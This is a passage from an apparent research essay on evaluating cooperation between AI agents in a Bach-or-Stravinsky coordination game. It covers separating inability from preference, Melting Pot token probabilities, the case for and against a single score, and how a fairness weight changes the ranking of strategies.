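Finally, an evaluation should separate inability to reach an outcome from a preference against it. If an agent rarely reaches S, researchers can pair it with a partner that always plays its part in S. An agent that still misses S has a coordination problem, and its record is weak evidence about its values. In Melting Pot, where players collect tokens on a map, two agents that agree on an outcome may still miss it because they collected too few tokens. Each player starts with one token of each kind, and its tokens set the probability of each choice. If two players each collect five more Bach tokens, each chooses Bach with probability 6/7, and together they earn about 3.8 points on average instead of the 5 they would earn if both always chose Bach.

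The same distinction applies to training methods. If utilitarian training sometimes ends at S, researchers can start some runs with both agents already playing B. If the agents stay at B, those in the runs that ended at S probably failed to find it, whereas agents that leave B are learning to avoid it.

### The case for a single score

Reporting all this makes agents harder to compare. Developers need a ranking to choose between two agents, and researchers need one to tell whether a new method is an improvement. Agapiou and colleagues chose one main metric because they wanted a rigorous and clearly interpretable way to compare algorithms. They also point out that total reward cannot be used to compare algorithms in every game, since it is always zero in a zero-sum game.

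A single score makes sense when its purpose determines whose payoffs count. A company that wants an agent to bargain for it can reasonably rank agents by the company's payoff, and a public agency can use the welfare function it is prepared to defend. Neither should present its ranking as a neutral measure of cooperation.

Scoring agents requires assumptions beyond whose payoffs count. Tewolde and colleagues argue that in games where interests partly conflict, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population of other agents. They therefore rank models by average payoff against all the models tested, by payoff after more successful models have become more common, and by a rating based on the incentive to switch models. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth of six by the first method, fourth by the second and joint third by the third.

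Researchers can still make a ranking easy to use by stating how far it depends on a value judgement. Suppose a score adds k times the smaller payoff to the total. Always playing B then scores 5 + k, always playing S scores 4 + 2k, and alternating scores 4.5 + 1.5k. B ranks first when k is below 1, S ranks first when k is above 1, and all three tie when k is 1. Readers who know this threshold can apply their own view of fairness without repeating the experiment. All three beat persistent mismatch for any k of zero or more, so people who disagree about fairness can still agree that agents that never coordinate have failed.
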